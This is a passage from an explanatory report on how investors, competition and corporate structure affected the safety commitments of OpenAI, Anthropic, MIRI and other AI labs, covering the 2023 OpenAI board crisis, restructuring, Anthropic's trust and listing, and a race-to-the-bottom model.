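Critics thought the secrecy could itself make AI less safe. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. He said, as an example, that he would not trust a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, accepted that a company had every right to keep its methods secret, but asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access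 for that reason. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but that companies should not make these decisions alone.

Some people also suspected a legal motive. Artists and the photo company Getty Images were suing the makers of image generators for training on copyrighted work, and describing GPT-4's training data might have invited similar lawsuits. Sutskever said OpenAI withheld information about the data for much the same reason it withheld the model's size, because "training data is technology". He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data included no pirated material.

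OpenAI still did some of what the Charter had led people to expect. It published a long account of GPT-4's risks, released its software for testing models, and said it planned to give further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness.

### Competition also brought some openness back

Sutskever predicted in 2023 that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed OpenAI's lead with models that anyone could download, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing, according to Fortune (2025). That August, Fortune reported that OpenAI had released an open model, though the company kept its strongest models closed.

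Naveen Rao, an executive at the software company Databricks, saw a commercial reason for the change. An open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or the API. Investors who want growth therefore do not always want secrecy. But a safety-minded lab might also have become more open at that point, because withholding a model does much less to prevent harm once a similar one is freely available.

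Altman's 2026 statement of principles has no equivalent of the Charter's clause on publishing. It promises to put capable AI into as many people's hands as possible, mainly through products, and to be open about when and why OpenAI's operating principles change. Ten years earlier, Sutskever had given a similar explanation of the "Open" in OpenAI.

### MIRI kept secrets without investors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, relied on donations and sold nothing, yet it adopted a stricter policy than any of these companies. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), by its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

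Soares worried that a better theory of AI safety might also help people make AI more powerful. Some ideas might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the errors in a calculation but doesn't speed it up, and those would be safe to share. Other ideas might be like probability theory, which can't recognize pictures of cats by itself but which researchers relied on when they developed programs that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of idea it would find, and it might take years to find out.

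Soares also had reasons for keeping research private that were unrelated to danger. He thought MIRI's unfinished ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research. Researchers also reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they did not have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share. Soares compared this to the experience of startup founders who had found it useful to work in secret and to take money from people other than outside venture capitalists.

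Soares admitted that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to collaborate with outside researchers who cared about the same problems, and donors could no longer see most of the work they were funding. In the fundraiser that followed, MIRI raised $946,981 from 345 donors (MIRI, 2018). This was well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million, and there is no way to tell whether the policy discouraged anyone from donating.

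A lab can therefore become secretive without investors, and OpenAI might have done so even if it had stayed a charity. But MIRI gave up an audience and some collaborators to withhold ideas it had no way to sell, whereas OpenAI kept GPT-4's design from its rivals and began selling access to the model the day it was announced.

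## Who controlled OpenAI once investors had billions at stake?

In 2023 the nonprofit's board still had the legal power to run OpenAI, although Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to its for-profit subsidiary. That November the board fired Altman. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board. In October 2025 OpenAI removed its caps on investors' profits in a restructuring that new investors had made a condition of their funding.

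### Why the board fired Altman

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI. Altman and Brockman ran the company, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on technology policy at Georgetown University. McCauley told the court in Musk's lawsuit that when she joined in 2018, she thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But she said the structure worked only if managers kept the board informed.

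Two of OpenAI's directors, Toner and McCauley, learned that the company had launched ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to testimony that GeekWire reviewed. Altman said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but admitted that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the launch. Six weeks after the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman asked whether he had a preference, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, therefore had a say in the timing of the subscription.

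Toner also described lapses in safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to examine risky models before release. In testimony reported by Local News Matters (2026), she said Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without this body's approval. In November 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Altman told the directors that it did not need one.

Sutskever had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that one or all of the independent directors asked him to collect screenshots as evidence. The resulting memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. All four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss Altman. Their public statement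 (OpenAI, 2023) said they did so because he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which made it harder for them to do their job.

It is unclear how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the dismissal, blamed a loss of trust. OpenAI's published summary of the review says the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents but never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation. Toner's testimony also makes trust and safety hard to separate, because safety was one of the subjects on which she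 thought Altman had not been fully candid.

### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors told Murati, by then chief technology officer, that they wanted her as interim chief executive. On Friday she phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman they were removing him. Nobody had consulted Microsoft. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned within hours, as did the head of research and a few other researchers. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees were telling Altman and Brockman that they would resign too.

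On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea", and by evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated hiring the team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares.

Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

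On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Beltran (2023), in *OpenAI’s investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*, reported that OpenAI's VC investors were also fighting for Altman's return and that some were considering suing the directors. Even interim CEO Emmett Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

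By Tuesday night the directors had agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever voted for it because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he testified. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

### Did the investors or the employees bring him back?

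The employees' threat to leave probably mattered most, because it would have left the board in control of a company with almost no staff. Investors could have sued, but they had signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns, so they might well have lost. The directors had reportedly expected pressure from investors and the press, and misjudged how their own staff would react.

But investors made it much easier for the staff to leave. Without Microsoft's offer, 700 people would have had to find new jobs and give up shares that might soon be worth a fortune. In a message to employees after the crisis, Altman thanked Microsoft's executives and wrote that they had been ready to welcome everyone if the effort to return failed.

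The employees were also about to make money from a sale of existing OpenAI shares, led by the VC firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Within hours of the firing, Thrive put the deal on hold. Reuters published the news by Sunday in *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023), so employees knew what they might lose before they signed the letter. Once Altman was back, The Information reported that the sale was on track again, for up to $1 billion of stock. Divided equally among 700 people, that would be about $1.4 million each, although other shareholders could sell too.

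Money can't be the whole explanation, because some researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered them anything. At least one employee, Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, signed for the sake of safety. She testified that she feared her colleagues would otherwise go to Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a news report reposted by SarkariForms.

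The investors did not all want the same thing. Microsoft had little to fear if Altman and his team moved there, whereas Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive might have been left with worthless shares. The venture firms could have funded Altman if he started a new company, but not if he joined Microsoft.

Microsoft had more direct influence over the choice of the new board. Altman texted its executives to ask about candidates, and Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong strong no". GeekWire reports that Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and acknowledged opposing both because of their links to competitors. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. But Summers was appointed even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him "too risky". Nadella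 testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion.

None of Microsoft's candidates for OpenAI's new board had a background in safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said he didn't think safety had been the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure that "OpenAI doesn't blow up". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he thought somebody on the old board should have called him before firing Altman, given how much Microsoft had invested. After the firing, Microsoft pushed for a non-voting observer's seat, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024), and held it for about eight months.

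### A fifth of the computing power

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had made its most specific safety commitment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

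The promise was less generous than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company later doubled its supply, the commitment would be only 10% of the total. It also set no schedule. One person familiar with the team said nobody had explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

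Six sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew's summary, the *New Yorker* put the team's share at about 1% to 2%. The researchers still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had kept them from pursuing their more ambitious ideas.

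Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after the November crisis, when the team lost the protection of Sutskever, who never returned to work. If they are right, the failed dismissal hurt safety research by removing its most powerful advocate. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start, which is compatible with the shortage getting worse later. If that is true, OpenAI was already putting other work first while the old board was in charge.

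Altman and Brockman defended OpenAI's approach to safety in their reply to Leike, saying they wanted to concentrate on rigorously testing the models they were developing and put less weight on theory about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took seriously the case for moving safety researchers into the wider research division, although he thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. Researchers may well have more influence on a model if they work beside the people building it. That could justify closing the team, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had failed to supply the chips while the team existed.

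No investor in these accounts asked OpenAI to cut the team's computing power. The pattern is consistent with products crowding out safety research, because any chip the team used was unavailable for products. In early 2023, before the pledge, OpenAI was so short of capacity that it had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up for ChatGPT. A lab with no investors might also have favored its main models over safety research, but it would not have had paying customers competing for the same chips.

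Campbell similarly testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on products while she was there. She said the company told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team, AGI Readiness. OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her continue the work. Under cross-examination, she accepted that commercial products needed enormous computing power but said the mission did not necessarily need it.

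### Money that depended on a new structure

Investors in OpenAI mostly accepted its unusual structure until 2024. Those who joined its October 2024 funding round could reportedly reclaim their money if the company did not restructure. That December, OpenAI announced that it would unwind the capped-profit company.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of its 2025 commitment depend on the same change. According to court exhibits described by GeekWire, a SoftBank-led financing that OpenAI called Project Sakura could proceed only if the restructuring closed by the end of the year. These are the clearest written terms in this history in which investors required an AGI company to change who controlled it or who profited from it.

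The conditions mattered because they set a deadline for the restructuring and made it very expensive for OpenAI to back out. They do not show that investors forced the change on unwilling managers. In May 2025 Altman told employees that OpenAI was moving from its "complex capped-profit" arrangement to a normal one in which everyone held stock. A simpler company would be easier to finance, and uncapped shares could be worth more to the staff too.

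Microsoft also had to agree to the restructuring. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but confirmed that the veto in its 2019 contract covered the restructuring. SoftBank's money therefore depended on Microsoft's consent, which gave Microsoft a strong bargaining position.

Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, put it at $353 billion. In September, Microsoft and OpenAI provisionally agreed that Microsoft would own 32.5% of OpenAI, which the SoftBank round then diluted to 27%. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

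### What the nonprofit lost and kept

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake in the company at about 27% and the combined stake of employees and other investors at 47%, which leaves about 26% for the foundation.

| | Before | After October 2025 |
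|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped at a multiple of their investment | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the shares |
| Control of the company | The nonprofit's board governed it | The foundation appoints and removes its directors |
| Directors' priorities | The Charter came before investors | Mission balanced against shareholders, but ahead of them on safety and security |
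| Who can declare AGI | OpenAI's board | An independent panel |
| Microsoft's rights to technology after AGI | None under the first agreements | Rights continue through 2032 |

The foundation's largest financial loss was giving up its claim to profits above the caps. The deal implied a $500 billion valuation, which made Microsoft's 27% stake worth about $135 billion, already more than the $92 billion maximum in its 2023 plans. But the caps had been loosening before OpenAI abolished them. GeekWire reports that a footnote in the Microsoft memo with the $92 billion figure described increases of 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double the maximum in four years.

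The change to the AGI clause could matter more for safety. Under earlier terms, OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that the company had reached AGI. The board no longer has this power, which it could have used if it feared what Microsoft, its largest investor, would do with the technology.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to approve its plan. They were concerned about the company's charitable mission, so they negotiated with it for months and raised the possibility of blocking the plan. The deal they accepted requires that the foundation have a decisive role in safety and security decisions, and that those decisions put the mission first. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" on the public's behalf.

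The foundation's independence from the company is limited. Seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. If the foundation wanted to remove the company's directors for neglecting safety, most of its own directors would be voting on themselves. Nadella also testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. A foundation with few staff would have to rely on the company for most of what it knew about a new model, much as the 2023 board had relied on Altman.

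Lawyers at the trial argued over whether the nonprofit had got a fair price. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, said the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it received. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more.

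### The verdict and the planned listing

Musk asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to charity and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, including the one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its charitable purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

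The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also heard little about the 2025 restructuring, because the judge limited questions about a deal OpenAI made after Musk sued. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

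Brockman, an OpenAI founder who in 2017 had asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, testified at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By then investors valued the whole company at $852 billion.

Grinstein (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on June 8, three weeks after the verdict. In July, Scott (2026) wrote in *Apple IP Lawsuit Against OpenAI (OPAI.PVT) Could Push Highly Anticipated IPO* that an intellectual-property lawsuit from Apple could delay the listing until 2027.

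## Can a company's legal form protect safety commitments from investors?

A company's legal form can protect directors who want to keep a safety commitment, but it does little to make reluctant directors keep one. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), and both give some control to people investors do not choose. Anthropic is the better test because its founders had worked at OpenAI and could design their own structure from the start, but the company still dropped its best-known safety commitment in February 2026.

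### What a PBC's directors must do

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must put shareholders first. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must instead balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

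The law does not specify how much weight directors should give each interest. If a board canceled a profitable model because it looked dangerous, an investor who sued would probably lose, but a board could also weigh the same facts and release the model. Fried and Reiter point out that Anthropic's directors could always choose to put investors first.

The people a safety commitment is meant to protect cannot enforce it, because PBC directors owe duties only to the company and its shareholders. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing duty. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation, 2% was worth $7.6 billion, so going public would let far more shareholders sue, including any who thought the company was spending too much on safety.

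Like Vicarious's special charter, PBC status therefore permits a safety commitment but doesn't require one, which may be why venture capitalists readily fund PBCs. OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security, but OpenAI accepted the stricter terms under pressure from two attorneys general, who had authority over it because it began as a charity.

### Ben & Jerry's and the risk of guardians

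Some founders have given power to what Fried and Reiter call "self-appointed mission guardians". These people choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of the mission. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests could sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors control the Ben & Jerry's board. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand and its social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finances. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about two decades. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its agreement with its Israeli licensee.

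Several US states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the chief executive resigned. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months, though other troubles probably account for part of that. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had hurt the investors and brought about the sales that they themselves had wanted to stop, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

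Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, when the board's attempt to remove Altman endangered the investors' money and ended with most of the directors leaving. Critics usually say guardians will give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, because nobody can replace them and no pay scheme can reward them for serving humanity well.

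Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule, and both have another explanation. Unilever could get around the Ben & Jerry's directors because it controlled the business. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but had no way to keep the staff. Guardians with more power, or better judgment about when to use it, might have done better. Fried also gave expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes, which may have influenced his view of it.

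### The case for guardians, and for a safety committee

The main argument for guardians is that nobody else at a company both knows what it is building and has a duty to consider outsiders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have suitable incentives when their decisions would have effects far beyond Anthropic. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians could benefit society, since governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology. Guardians might also do some unseen good if managers drop a reckless plan rather than face a fight with the guardians.

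Companies can prosper for decades under bodies that investors do not control. A trust holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors at the drug company Novo Nordisk. But both bodies need profits to pay for their missions, so they rarely have reason to oppose investors. A body that protects an AI company's safety commitments may have to stop the company from doing something profitable.

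Even guardians who did this well might achieve little at a single company, because competitors without guardians could take up whatever that company abandoned. A law that applied to many companies would reduce this problem. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, and concluded that special structures at individual firms create conflicts of their own.

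A mandatory committee would make particular directors responsible for asking about safety, even at startups whose founders had never considered it. But Fan and Nguyen explain that venture investors often hold most of a startup's votes. Those investors could choose the committee's members unless the law also controlled who could sit on it. A rule for startups would also leave out labs inside large companies, such as Google DeepMind.

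### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, a few months before OpenAI's crisis. The trust has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and have no financial stake in the company. They elect some of the directors, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over strategy or daily management.

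The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was due to rise to two and then three, either on fixed dates or sooner if the company raised enough money. Raising billions from investors therefore gave the trust the right to elect a majority sooner, whereas a startup's funding rounds usually give investors more control.

The trust can now elect four of seven directors, but its majority has been weaker than that suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), found that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. In early October its directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie. Under an earlier charter, some decisions could also require approval from either an investor-elected director or 61% of the board, which is more than the 57%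 that four of seven directors make up. The September 2026 charter no longer contains that rule, though an unpublished agreement with investors may still give their director special powers.

A sufficiently large majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's lawyers, writing in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), called this "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic did not publish the threshold. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that the company had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

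Fried and Reiter call the clause a "kill switch" and think it improves the design. They expect trustees to avoid extreme decisions for fear of dismissal. They also doubt that investors would use the switch if humanity were really in danger, because many would support the trustees and others would fear public anger or government action. This assumes that investors would recognize the danger. In a real dispute, the trustees and investors would probably disagree about whether the model was dangerous, and investors with billions of dollars at stake would have a reason to believe it was safe. Fried told Gioino that the arrangement had not yet been tested.

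### Does the investors' power survive the listing?

Anthropic filed publicly for a stock-market listing on October 26, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
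| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not elect | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Together they hold roughly a tenth of the company, but their single Class F share lets them outvote everyone else on general matters. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this voting power was meant partly to insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked existing shareholders to approve the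 change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

Outside investors will probably no longer be able to dismiss the trust by themselves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. They therefore now hold most of the power to override it, though it is less clear whether outside shareholders keep any. loops found no override clause in the charter in force before the listing and inferred that the clause must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

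Public investors could gain influence later. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose this share once fewer than three of them have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that, since it would still choose most of the directors.

For now, the structure does more to protect the founders from investors than to hold them to a safety commitment. Employees might not restrain the founders, because many stand to profit from growth, and OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board. The trust could resist the founders, but in October its four members were a health charity executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than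 AI safety.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the original text said this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models became too capable for the safeguards in place. A longtime critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, as Ulysses was bound to the mast so that he could not steer towards the sirens.

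In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Fried and Reiter, the company had previously paused work on models it might classify as dangerous, but said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition.

Anthropic's reasoning is partly persuasive, since one lab's pause may prevent little harm if a similar model is already available. But Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause was valuable mainly because it applied even when others kept going. A pause would have hurt Anthropic far more in 2026 than in 2023.

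No public evidence shows an investor asking for the change. Anthropic had announced $30 billion in new funding on February 12, twelve days before the *Journal*'s report, so it was not about to run out of money. The investors in that round valued it at $380 billion and presumably expected rapid growth, which a long pause would have put at risk. The timing is therefore as consistent with indirect investor pressure as it is with competition. The trust already had the right to choose most of the board, but its directors either agreed with the change or did not stop it.

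The listing documents give more information about what a pause would cost Anthropic in the future. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. He reports that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but wants any broader slowdown to apply to the whole industry. He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in the filing, so that it sounds more like a normal company. If he is right, prospective investors have influenced how Anthropic describes its safety commitments, whatever caused the February decision.

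Lichtenberg notes that the filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Managers who believe that would find it very hard to justify pausing while rivals continued, even if no shareholder objected.

### Safe Superintelligence

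Sutskever tried to avoid the pressure to sell products. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. It raised $1 billion that September from investors including the venture firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. By April 2025, investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product.

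Sutskever was on OpenAI's board when its guardians failed, but Gioino notes that he set up no guardians at his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Without them, the company depends on his resolve and on how long its investors will wait. A ten-year fund that invested in 2024 would normally need to sell its shares by the mid-2030s at the latest.

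## Was it investor pressure, or would other forces have done the same?

OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety promises after raising billions of dollars, but investors may not have been the reason. Over the same years, computing costs rose sharply, more labs began competing, and employees' shares became very valuable. Some founders may also have wanted wealth or power from the start.

### The cost of computing

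*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated what developers spent on hardware and energy to train 41 of the largest models of their time. The cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, enough to multiply it more than 400 times in seven years. The paper put GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, counting only the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million.

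Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's costs, reports faster growth of 3.5-fold a year in *Trends in AI*. Such estimates are uncertain, and Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outsiders have typically overestimated the computing used for Anthropic's models. But training runs are only part of a lab's costs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

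Donations could not have paid for frontier AI development. The $133.2 million that OpenAI collected in donations through 2021 would have bought about a sixth of GPT-4's hardware. It might have covered renting the hardware for the final training run, but someone much richer would still have had to own it. Sales weren't enough either. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection in late 2025 was that it would lose $5.2 billion that year on $4.5 billion of revenue.

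Lenders came closest to offering money without a say in how the lab behaved. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's computing. About $34.5 billion of it pays for chips that Anthropic leases for five years. The lenders get interest and a claim on the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are sold, agreed to cover some losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. Lenders who lack Broadcom's protection and are repaid last get 8.5%.

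A lender gains nothing extra if a company grows a hundredfold, so it has less reason than a venture capitalist to encourage gambles. But Anthropic owes its lease payments whether or not it thinks its next model is safe to release, which makes a long pause harder to afford. Debt financing also came late. Lenders could look at Anthropic's fast-growing sales in 2026, whereas OpenAI had no product to borrow against in 2019.

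The cost of computing explains why labs needed rich funders and why those funders could bargain so hard, but it doesn't explain every term they obtained. OpenAI didn't have to remove its profit caps just because chips were expensive, and a funder with other aims could have asked for something else. Voss's research in the 2000s stopped because his customers wanted a different product, not because of computing costs.

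### Competition between labs

Labs can also give up safety without any investors. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

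A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. Both start with full precautions. If one team cuts its safety level *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, which raises its expected value by about 0.01. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting, and the other team reasons the same way. As both cut further, winning becomes less valuable because it is more likely to end in disaster. Teams stop gaining from cuts when *s* reaches 0.5, where the chance of disaster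 is 50%.

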